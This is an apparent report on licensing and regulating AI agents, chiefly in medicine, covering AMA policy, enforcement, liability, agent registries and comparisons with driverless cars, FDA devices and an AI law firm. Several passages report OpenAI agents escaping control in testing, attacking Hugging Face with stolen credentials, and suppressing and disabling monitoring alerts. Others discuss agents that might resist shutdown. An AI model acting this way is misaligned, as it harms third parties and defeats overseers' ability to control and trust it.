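In November 2026, the AMA published an article on its new policy, headlined "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI", and a news release titled *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*. The association had resolved in June to lobby for laws requiring that AI tools "be used at the direction of the treating physician", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026).

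The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said in June that patients deserve care "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs." The AMA also wants physicians to review insurers' decisions when AI recommends denying care, and auditors to check the insurers' tools after any major change to the model. In those disputes, physicians and patients usually both want the insurer to pay. Their interests can diverge when an agent offers a $4 renewal that a physician would otherwise provide.

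In *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a draft resolution for the AMA's private-practice section, Tyroch (2026) asked for model laws that would prevent AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care. He also asked for a law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from "enabling" licenses for AI, although licenses are issued by state boards, not the federation. The preamble lists three ways AI can help patients and five political or commercial developments, including Utah's pilot and the Cicero Institute's bill, but mentions no patient injuries.

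Under existing AMA policy, which the resolution reprints, a "qualified human" should be able to override AI in medical decisions, with few exceptions. The policy defines that human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. A nurse practitioner would therefore not qualify to supervise an AI that prescribes a drug, even if the nurse practitioner may legally prescribe that drug without a physician. This is hard to justify as a precaution against AI.

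Another part of the same policy is more open to autonomous AI. It says that oversight should depend on the risk of harm, and that developers of autonomous systems should carry liability insurance and accept responsibility for failures. In October, the AMA released a framework that requires agentic AI to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026). This requirement is hard to reconcile with a permanent refusal to license AI, unless the AMA means that an agent can earn a larger role but never an independent one.

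By contrast, 2024 guidance from the FSMB, which represents state medical boards, focused on physicians who use AI and stressed that humans remain accountable (FSMB, 2024). In May 2026, the FSMB formed a group to write recommendations or model guidelines on AI for state boards (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). FSMB president Humayun Chaudhry called the boards "the front line of patient protection" and said they needed tools to maintain accountability as AI became more autonomous.

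The federation's recommendations, which followed in December, call for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The page's title describes them as "doctor-level standards". An agent could in principle meet such a standard, unlike a rule that only humans qualify. But the recommendations have no force until the state boards, which have physician majorities, adopt them.

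Some supporters of strict rules have no medical income to protect. The consumer group Public Citizen asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to oppose AI that performs acts of medical practice "absent clear physician accountability." Its *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) argues that there is little independent evidence that AI can safely renew long-term medication, and that injured patients may struggle to find out who was responsible or to get the records they need. These are good reasons to demand evidence, open records and a company that can pay damages, but weaker reasons to require a physician's approval in every case, since a hurried approval would provide none of those things.

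### What do the critics say?

Critics of these restrictions argue that many people who would use AI have no professional to go to. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little help or none with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. More than 120 million Americans live in areas the federal government considers short of mental health professionals. For these people, a ban on AI may mean going without help or turning to a general-purpose chatbot.

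A related complaint is that requiring a professional's approval raises prices, because it adds the cost of that professional's time to every case. The professionals also have a financial interest in the rule, as physicians do in the limits on nurse practitioners. The AMA supports both kinds of restriction, which could reflect a consistent concern for either safety or income.

AI companies that complain about protectionism also have money at stake, since they gain from describing every safety rule as a barrier to access. Poor access does not show that a particular product works. In the study by Bean and colleagues, chatbots gave people no advantage over their usual sources, so a cheap AI service may add little.

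### How to tell protection from protectionism

Motives are hard to prove, and one rule can protect both patients and incomes. It is more useful to ask four questions about the rule itself:

- Is the harm documented?
- Is the rule narrower than the harm, or wider?
- Would it bind a human who posed the same risk?
- Does it name evidence that would lift it?

The order against DoNotPay does well on all four criteria. The company had made a claim it never tested, and the order restricts such claims without banning the service. A human who advertised falsely would face the same law, and the company may make the claim once it has proof. The North Carolina dentists' campaign against cheaper teeth whitening would have done badly on them.

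California's ban on deception also does well. Pennsylvania's complaint describes the problem in detail, though it is less clear how many people have been harmed because they believed a chatbot had a license. California's ban is narrow, since a company can comply by changing its wording. A human who falsely claims a medical license breaks the same underlying laws. The ban includes no standard of evidence for lifting it, but it doesn't need one, because a false claim to hold a license is false however skilled the chatbot is. However, the ban protects people too little, since an app that is openly labeled as an AI could recommend a dangerous dose without violating it.

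The case for the Illinois law is more mixed. The danger is real, and parents have sued both Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in their chatbots. But those chatbots were general-purpose products, which the law probably does not cover unless someone offers them as therapy. The law does ban products designed for therapy, even though their developers have more reason to test them on patients and plan for emergencies.

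Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested one such product, Therabot, in a 2025 trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among participants with depression who used it, symptoms fell by 51 percent on average, more than in the waitlist group. Staff read the conversations and stepped in when necessary, so the trial suggests that supervised use can help but does not show that Therabot is safe unsupervised. Yet Illinois appears to forbid even supervised use, because a therapist may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with a client, including practice between sessions that the therapist reads afterward.

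Illinois bars unlicensed people as well as AI systems from offering therapy, which counts in the law's favor. But the law exempts peer support and religious counseling, where an untrained person may talk to someone who is suicidal. And unlike a person, an AI system cannot qualify for a license, however well it performs.

The law doesn't specify what evidence would lift the ban, and the ban has no expiry date. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members provide therapy, supported the law. Legislators could keep most of the protection while letting therapists use a tested chatbot under supervision, and allowing the chatbot more independence if trials showed that it reliably recognized a crisis and brought in a human. They could also make the ban expire after three years unless they voted to renew it, so that its supporters would have to defend it against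 newer evidence.

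## Can a license be enforced against software?

A state can enforce a license for an AI agent, but only by acting against the companies behind it, because the agent has no career or savings to lose. In one respect this is easier than disciplining people, since a single order can stop or correct every copy. But the state must identify which agent acted and which company is responsible, and stopping the agent may leave patients without care.

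### What does an agent have to lose?

Discipline deters people because a license is worth a lot to its holder. Suppose a physician earns $300,000 a year, could earn $100,000 in other work, and has 20 years left before retirement. Revocation would cost that physician $4 million. A 1 percent chance of revocation is therefore an expected loss of $40,000, so a shortcut that saves $10,000 is not worth the risk.

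Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Many of their failures also come from incompetence, which threats cannot fix. Giving agents these motives could backfire, because an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

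In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think penalties could work on some agents. They argue that agents already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users, and that even careful companies cannot foresee or watch every decision. An agent that needs money and computing power to reach its goals would have a reason to avoid losing them. They therefore propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, and injured people could sue it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's president has proposed a similar law.

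An A-corp would do little to help enforce a license to renew prescriptions. As Hadfield and colleagues note, existing law can hold companies accountable, and owners could use a separate legal person to escape liability. If an A-corp with $50,000 in assets injured a patient who needed $1 million of care, the patient would recover little unless the owners or an insurer were also liable. A developer can also retrain a faulty agent directly, without relying on the threat of a penalty to change its behavior.

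### How much does suspension hurt a company?

The harm a suspension does to a company depends on how much of its revenue comes from the agent. If a renewal agent brings in $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would lose only 0.05 percent of it, perhaps less than the cost of testing the agent properly, while a start-up that sells nothing else could go bankrupt.

The large developer may treat an occasional suspension as a business expense, unless the bad publicity hurts its other products. The start-up has a strong reason to be careful, but also to hide any error that could close it. Its owners might also start a new company and apply again. The Cicero Institute's model bill requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns at least 10 percent of an applicant, but those checks would not reveal that an owner's last company had lost its license, so states should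 ask for that history too.

Fines can make up for a weak threat of suspension if they are large enough. If skipping a safety test saves $2 million and the state has a 10 percent chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $20 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. The bill allows a fine for each violation on each day, but leaves the amount blank for the state to fill in.

General consumer law can be much weaker. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that about 700 of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security testing in July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents. If each incident counted as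 one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total little more than $400,000.

A court could count many more violations, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes in how the company works, which could matter more than the fines. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

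### What happens when every copy has the same flaw?

Suppose 1,000 physicians each treat 1,000 patients a year, and each physician has a 1 percent chance of picking up a dangerous habit that harms a tenth of those patients. About ten physicians will do so, harming about 1,000 patients in total. In almost every year, the total will be between 300 and 2,000.

Suppose copies of one agent treat the same million patients, and the agent has the same 1 percent chance of a flaw that harms a tenth of them. The average is still 1,000 patients harmed a year, but the agent harms nobody in 99 years out of 100 and harms 100,000 patients in the other year.

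A clean record is therefore less reassuring for an agent than for a whole profession, because several good years could precede a disaster. But a flaw that affects so many people should produce a recognizable pattern of complaints, and a board could order a single patch to remove it everywhere, then have the new version tested. When a board discovers a bad habit among physicians, it has to persuade or retrain them one by one.

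Suspending an agent also affects all its patients at once. Suppose an agent that handles 1,000 prescription renewals a day develops a flaw that causes a serious error in one of every 1,000. Suspending it for 30 days prevents 30 serious errors. If a tenth of the 30,000 affected patients cannot get their tablets elsewhere, and going without seriously harms one in 200 of them, the suspension seriously harms 15 people. If more than a fifth cannot get their tablets elsewhere, the suspension does more harm than the flaw would have.

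An order narrower than full suspension is often better. The state could block the one drug involved, stop the agent from taking new patients, require physician approval again, or make the company return to the previous version. It could reserve full suspension for cases where nobody knows which patients are in danger.

The Cicero Institute's bill covers permanent closure better than temporary suspension. Every company must have a wind-down plan for insolvency, revocation or leaving the market. The plan must name an organization that will receive all patient records within 72 hours, and the state can seize the company's bond to carry out the plan. But the bill does not specify who would treat the patients, and a temporary suspension would not clearly trigger the plan. If the whole state relied on one agent, its maker would know that the state could hardly suspend it. To make the threat of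 suspension credible, the state would need a second licensed service or enough clinicians on call.

### Who holds the license when several companies build the agent?

One company may train the model inside a prescription-renewal agent, another may write the agent's instructions, a third may supply its drug-interaction checker, and a clinic may use the agent. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why none of them has all the relevant information. The model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the clinic, which knows its patients, may never hear about those weaknesses. The companies in between often adapt the model without the developer's technical expertise.

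Some faults arise only when the parts work together. For example, the drug-interaction tool might return an empty list when two drugs are safe together, but also when its database is offline. The agent might then approve a dangerous combination because it found no warnings. The model's developer could say that the model read the list correctly, and the toolmaker could say that its manual explained what an empty list means.

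Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible but also regulate its suppliers. The Cicero Institute's approach is simpler, because the license belongs to the company that operates the clinical service. A patient or regulator has one company to pursue, and that company must settle with its suppliers.

Licensing the operator works only if the operator has some power over its suppliers. Bovell observes in *Should AI Agents Require a License?* that AI companies tend to push liability onto the businesses that use their models. A small telehealth company could be liable for a model that its supplier can change without notice. The state could refuse to license the company unless its supplier agreed in writing to announce changes in advance, keep old versions available and help with investigations. A supplier that wanted medical customers would then have to accept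 those terms, even if the state did not license it directly.

### Who pays for the injury?

According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, Bressman and colleagues would shift liability from the clinician and the institution to the developer as the AI gains independence. The journal's editorial proposed much the same division.

Such a division gives developers a reason to keep a token reviewer. Suppose a developer expects $2 million a year in claims from an unsupervised agent. Paying a clinician $200,000 to approve every decision could shift those claims to the clinician and the clinic, even if the clinician had only seconds for each case. It would be better to divide liability, as Kolt suggests, according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. A clinician who had no time to check would then bear little of the liability.

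Under the Cicero Institute's bill, the licensed company owes the patient a professional duty and can face a malpractice suit. Its medical director is not automatically liable for what the agent does. The bill caps damages for non-economic harm, such as pain, while the company has a provisional license and substantially complies with the law. The cap does not cover gross negligence, recklessness or willful misconduct, and patients can still recover all their medical bills and lost wages.

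The cap would most reduce compensation for people without wages to lose. If an agent's mistake destroyed a retired teacher's kidneys, much of the loss would be pain and years of dialysis sessions, whereas a 40-year-old engineer could also claim decades of earnings. Retired people are also more likely to take long-term medication. The cap also applies when the state knows least about the agent. Some states already cap such damages for physicians, so applying the same cap to agents would at least be consistent, but a lower cap for agents would make patients subsidize the experiment.

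The bill also requires malpractice insurance, and gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example. Those amounts might suit a single specialist, but if a flaw harmed 100,000 patients, $3 million would provide $30 for each. The bill tells companies to take the number of patients into account, so a state could demand far more coverage. Insurers may be reluctant to provide that coverage, because they rely on most customers having no claim in a given year, and a flaw in an agent would produce claims against all its copies at once.

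Kolt uses agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, as a guide to what a clinic should be liable for, but does not argue that it already applies to software. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an employer is liable for wrongful acts that it authorized or later approved, and for its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or keeping an agent. A clinic could be negligent if it chose a renewal agent without asking for test results, or kept using one after a month of similar complaints.

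Liability for negligence normally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behavior is hard to predict. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the limit is less of an obstacle, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. A clinic can foresee that an agent might miss a dangerous combination of drugs, even though it may not foresee that the agent will do so by misreading an empty list. A company also cannot easily blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

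Kolt also warns that agency law expects more care from someone with special skills, so a developer that builds a medical agent might face a stricter standard than one whose general-purpose agent gives the same advice. Large developers might then leave medical agents to smaller companies with less money for safety. A license could avoid this by applying one standard to everyone who performs the task, whatever they call the product.

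### Which agent did it?

Arbel and colleagues imagine a family that lets an AI assistant improve the home's internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

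Licensing cannot work under these conditions, because a state has to connect each action to a license holder before it can punish anyone. Companies also have a reason to make their agents hard to trace, since tracing can lead to liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Investigators traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that future attacks could be harder to trace.

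A registry designed at a workshop in August 2026 would work somewhat like license plates. A person or company would register an agent and receive an identifier that does not reveal the owner's name. If the agent caused harm, the registry could disclose the owner through a legal process. The agent's profile would list what the agent may do, who authorized it, and an "agent bill of materials" showing which models it contains and how they performed in tests.

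A pharmacy could use the registry to enforce a license. When an agent orders metformin, the pharmacy's software would check whether that agent may renew metformin in Utah and whether its license is current. If the state had suspended the license that morning, the pharmacy would reject the order even if the company had failed to switch the agent off. Bovell proposes a similar check for agents that spend money, in which the seller is responsible for confirming that the agent has a valid license. The workshop's design leaves checking optional, but the law should require it for prescriptions.

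The identifier must also distinguish between copies. If 1,000 copies share one identifier, a pharmacy can block them all, but investigators cannot tell whether an error came from the current version or from an update that 50 of them were testing.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration. Basic registration provides a unique identifier. Standard registration adds legal protections, including limited liability, to encourage companies to join. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees some money for claims, and an agreed method of settling disputes. The registry's data would also help insurers set prices. But limited liability would leave patients worse off if the bond were small, and a registered agent may still be incompetent.

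Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats registration as infrastructure that helps governments create and apply other rules. A discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner would create a federal registry of companies that provide agents, according to Enterprise DNA's *Senate AI AGENT Act Would Force Agent Providers to Register*. A registry of companies would be easier to run than a registry of agents, but it would not by itself show which agent ordered a drug.

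### What records would investigators need?

Suppose an agent renewed a blood thinner for a patient who had reported bleeding. A log would show what happened, but to find out whether the agent would make the same mistake with other patients, investigators need to run the same version on the same case repeatedly, perhaps 100 times. If the agent renews the drug in 60 of those runs, other patients are in immediate danger. If it does so once, the error is rare, but it still matters when the agent has many patients.

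The exemption for third-party models in the Cicero Institute's bill could make such a test impossible once the supplier retired the model. The state could require the supplier to keep the old model running for investigators, or to deposit a copy with a neutral organization. If the supplier refused, the state could limit the agent to tasks where an unexplained error would do little harm.

The bill makes companies keep old versions for two years, which is also too short. It requires their insurance to cover late claims for the state's malpractice deadline plus one year. If patients have two years to sue, the insurance must cover late claims for three years, but the company could delete the evidence after two.

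An agent's explanation of its own actions is no substitute for a log, because, as Reed and colleagues note, a language model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true. The log must also be stored where the agent cannot alter it. According to Boone's account of the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

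The Cicero Institute's bill also requires companies to report injuries, serious near misses and malfunctions, and it counts a failure to pass on an urgent case as an adverse event. This covers more than relying on patient complaints would. But the reporting clause sets no deadline, while Utah's pilots require a report within 24 hours of a severe event.

The dispute between California and OpenAI shows how hard it is to get such records after an incident. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports. Under a licensing system, the state could require full records as a condition of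 operating and suspend a company that withheld them, without first proving that the company had harmed anyone.

Bressman and colleagues propose a public database of disciplined models. It should list the underlying model as well as the product's brand name. If eight licensed services used the same model and one of them missed bleeding in patients on blood thinners, the state could have the other seven test the same case that day.

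### Could technical limits replace punishment?

Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software architecture can, in some ways, arguably control AI agents more strongly than the law disciplines human ones. In much existing software, one program makes a request and a server decides whether to grant it. A clinic's prescribing tool can use this separation to block a forbidden drug, so nobody has to catch and punish the agent afterward.

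The same method can enforce a suspension. The state could issue each agent a digital credential that expires every 24 hours and require pharmacies to check it. To suspend an agent, the state would stop renewing its credential. A failure in the state's system could also cut patients off from their medication, so pharmacies would need a backup, such as calling a physician or dispensing a few days' supply.

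These controls work only if agents cannot bypass them. According to Boone, OpenAI said that its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. The controls also do not stop an unlicensed agent from giving dangerous advice.

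## How do other ways of authorizing machines compare?

Regulators already let machines drive, diagnose eye disease and trade shares without a human approving each decision. They usually give a company permission for a limited use and hold the company responsible for what the machine does. Much of this resembles occupational licensing, except that existing practitioners, such as taxi drivers and eye doctors, have no vote on whether to admit the machines that compete with them.

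### Driverless cars in California

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also licenses human drivers. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and applying to deploy commercially. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began testing with safety drivers in 2014 and received its driverless testing permit in October 2018, according to California DMV. Charging passengers requires separate permission from the state's utilities commission, which approved a Waymo request in August (CPUC, 2026).

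The deployment rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe. The DMV approves the application if the company's testing satisfies it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. It may consult outside experts, but most of the evidence comes from the company.

The test miles alone are weak evidence of safety. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, calculated that for every million miles, human drivers in Waymo's cities have 4.06 crashes that they would typically report to the police. At that rate, an average driver would have about an 82 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without such a crash. A system three times as dangerous would have a 54 percent chance. Crashes that cause serious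 injury are much rarer, at about 0.21 per million miles in Waymo's human benchmark. By the rule of three, a company would need about 14 million miles without one to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers. The DMV must therefore rely heavily on the safety case.

The permit limits where and when the cars may drive, including the types of road, the top speed, the weather and the hours. The company must certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside those limits. To add a city or type of road, the company needs an amended permit and usually another 25,000 test miles. The list of changes that need an amendment does not include software updates that do not change the limits, and the permit has no expiry date.

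The state monitors the cars on the road instead of retesting each version. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles. They must also keep sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision for three years. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. The manufacturer must also have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee.

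### A good safety record and a freeway ban

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo's published figures imply that average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death over that distance, while its cars had about three. Its cars also had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

Independent research also found an advantage, though a smaller one. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, partly because the sample was small, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*.

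Even so, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from California freeways on November 11, 2026. That month, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another apparently tried to get around a police traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

The construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in crash statistics. Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets. A regulator looking only at the average record would have seen no reason to act before a car hit a road worker.

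Waymo had already tried to fix this fault. Earlier in the year it recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November it filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other intersections where a police officer directs traffic.

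Federal regulators are also investigating whether an earlier update fixed a different fault, in which Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A regulator should therefore test a patch before lifting a restriction.

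California's rules let the DMV suspend every vehicle under an open federal recall of its driving software, but the DMV limited its restriction to freeways. Most passengers therefore kept a service that is safer than the average human driver. The DMV went further with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023, and said the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year.

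### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility more finely. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. If nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, a separately licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. A person who sits in the driver's seat ready to take over is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The insurer compensates anyone the car injures and can then try to recover the money from the company at fault.

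Reed and colleagues say the vehicle certification scheme includes what is effectively a driving test. The government must write safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or drowsy.

Comparing machines with careful drivers rather than average ones could change a decision. Suppose careful drivers crash half as often as average ones. Waymo's overall crash rate in the IIHS study, 68 percent below the human average, would meet that standard, but its San Francisco rate, 35 percent below the average, would not. Nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers, so regulators will have to estimate the benchmark. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to pilot taxi-like services before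 then.

### Medical devices with one job

The FDA authorizes a medical device for a stated intended use. Most makers of AI tools show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, while a new kind of device needs its own evidence.

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A clinic worker photographs the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it correctly identified 87 percent of the patients who needed a referral and 91 percent of those who didn't. Its maker has said it carries malpractice insurance and accepts responsibility for the diagnosis. The FDA has since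 cleared competing systems, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

IDx-DR's scope was limited to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. Clinic staff can check these conditions before the software makes any judgment. A missed case is serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next screening to catch it.

A general-purpose language model has no such boundary. If each use needed a trial of 900 patients, a model that could perform 200 clinical tasks would need 180,000 patients. To make software changes easier, the FDA lets manufacturers get a plan for future updates approved in advance, including how they will test them. This works well when the manufacturer knows what will change, such as when it retrains the software on images from a second camera, but less well when a new base model may behave in ways nobody predicted.

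Monitoring after approval is also weak. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, cite an FDA estimate that people report only 0.5 percent of incidents involving medical devices. The user of an autonomous system is often a patient, who is less able than a physician to recognize a mistake. Morrell and colleagues propose that the FDA decide how much physician oversight each product needs, using the three levels that states apply to nurse practitioners. Only the lowest-risk products would work independently.

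Decision-support software is exempt from FDA device rules only if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA had generally treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. Under more permissive guidance issued in January 2026, it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Autonomous agents still fall under FDA regulation, and the agency had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service, according to LaRocco and colleagues.

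Two companies could therefore use the same model to choose the same drug, and the one that sends the order straight to a pharmacy would need FDA authorization, while the one that first asks a clinician to approve it might not. This gives companies another reason to keep a clinician who approves orders with little real review.

### An AI law firm

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, the first law firm there to provide services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. It charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter threatening a claim. In small claims, even the winner normally cannot recover a lawyer's fees from the other side, so a plumber who is owed £800 has little reason to hire a solicitor at £200 an hour.

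The SRA asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and manage the risk of invented facts. It did not examine the software as it would a trainee solicitor. Garfield's system is not allowed to propose case law, because language models are prone to making up cases. It takes each step only after the client approves it. The client can confirm that the customer owes £800 but may not notice a legal mistake, so this approval is a weak check on legal quality.

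Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other law firms. Co-founder Philip Young, a litigator, planned to check every output at first and only a sample later. The arrangement resembles the early stages of Utah's prescription pilots, but the SRA needed no waiver because it authorized an ordinary law firm that used AI for most of its work.

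A later court case showed how fragile this basis could be. English law lets anyone give most kinds of legal advice but reserves a few activities, including conducting litigation, for authorized people. In September 2025, the High Court held in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* that an employee without authorization could assist a solicitor with litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision. The professional body for legal executives challenged the ruling in the Court of Appeal. The case concerned human employees, but the same reasoning would make it risky for a solicitor to take responsibility for an AI system's litigation work without personally making the important decisions.

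### Software that invests and trades

In the United States, a company whose software chooses investments for customers normally has to register as an investment adviser, just like a firm of human advisers. This is stricter than registration in the usual sense, because advising without it is generally illegal. But the firm does not have to pass a test of competence, and it must tell clients that being registered does not imply any particular level of skill or training. It also has a fiduciary duty to act in their best interest.

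The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mostly enforces that duty after the fact. In 2018 it fined Wealthfront, an automated adviser, $250,000. Wealthfront had told clients it monitored their accounts for wash sales, trades that can cancel a tax benefit, but it did not. Wash sales occurred in at least 31 percent of the accounts using its tax strategy. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle charges that they had misled clients about the cost of holding part of their automated portfolios in cash. Enforcement after the fact can work reasonably well here because the records show every trade and money can repair most of the harm.

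Since 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokerage firms under SEC supervision, has required some people who work on trading algorithms to register as securities traders and pass an exam. The rule covers those primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, and those who supervise that work day to day. A junior programmer who only writes code to someone else's specification does not need to register.

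The exam covers trading and its rules, so it would do little to prevent an ordinary software error. In August 2012 a technician at Knight Capital failed to install new code on one of eight servers. The old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. A limit that automatically stopped orders after a set loss would have helped far more than a better-qualified designer. SEC rules already required brokers to have automatic limits, and the commission fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

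British financial regulation makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm's business. Reed and colleagues cite the Mills Review, a 2026 review for the UK's financial regulator, which warns that autonomous AI could make it hard to identify who was responsible for a decision. A manager who cannot predict or control what an agent does may be accountable only in name.

### What these systems share with licensing

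| System | Who holds the permission | Evidence | Scope | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's license | A person | Exams and supervised training | Nearly all of medicine | The physician, and often the employer |
| California's driverless cars | The manufacturer | Test miles in stages and a safety case | Named areas, roads, speeds and conditions | The manufacturer |
| UK self-driving cars | The authorized entity, and an operator if nobody in the car must be ready to drive | A test based on a careful and competent driver | Conditions set in the authorization | The insurer first, then the company at fault |
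| FDA-authorized devices | The manufacturer | A clinical study, or equivalence to an existing device | A stated intended use | Mainly the manufacturer, if clinicians use it as intended |
| Garfield | A law firm | The SRA's review of its safeguards | Debts of up to £10,000 | The firm and named solicitors |
| Automated investment advisers | The firm | Disclosures, with no test of skill | The services the firm describes to clients | The firm |
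| Trading algorithms | The brokerage firm, and the lead designer | An exam for the designer | Trading within automatic limits | Mainly the firm |

California's rules for self-driving cars borrow most from occupational licensing. Safety drivers do much the same job as a doctor supervising a medical resident, and each permit covers a defined scope, which the state can narrow. Britain adds an explicit standard based on human driving. All these regulators can withdraw permission or bar a company from the work, though California's experience suggests that partial restrictions are more useful day to day.

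No board of incumbents controls these decisions, which avoids the conflict of interest that North Carolina's dentists had. The two systems closest to self-regulation have safeguards against this conflict, since most members of the SRA's board are not lawyers and FINRA answers to the SEC. Public agencies have no wages of their own to protect, but they can still have other biases, such as a wish to attract technology companies.

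Most of these systems also do not require a personal license for the work itself. Law and finance still require one for a person responsible for the software. This restores part of the deterrence that an AI agent lacks, but only if that person has the time and authority to stop the software.

These systems are weakest in how they handle new versions. California does not require a new permit for an ordinary update, and the SEC does not test an automated adviser's software at all. The FDA's advance plans for updates are the best example to follow, but even they would be hard to apply to an agent that changes its base model every few months.

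### When would something lighter be enough?

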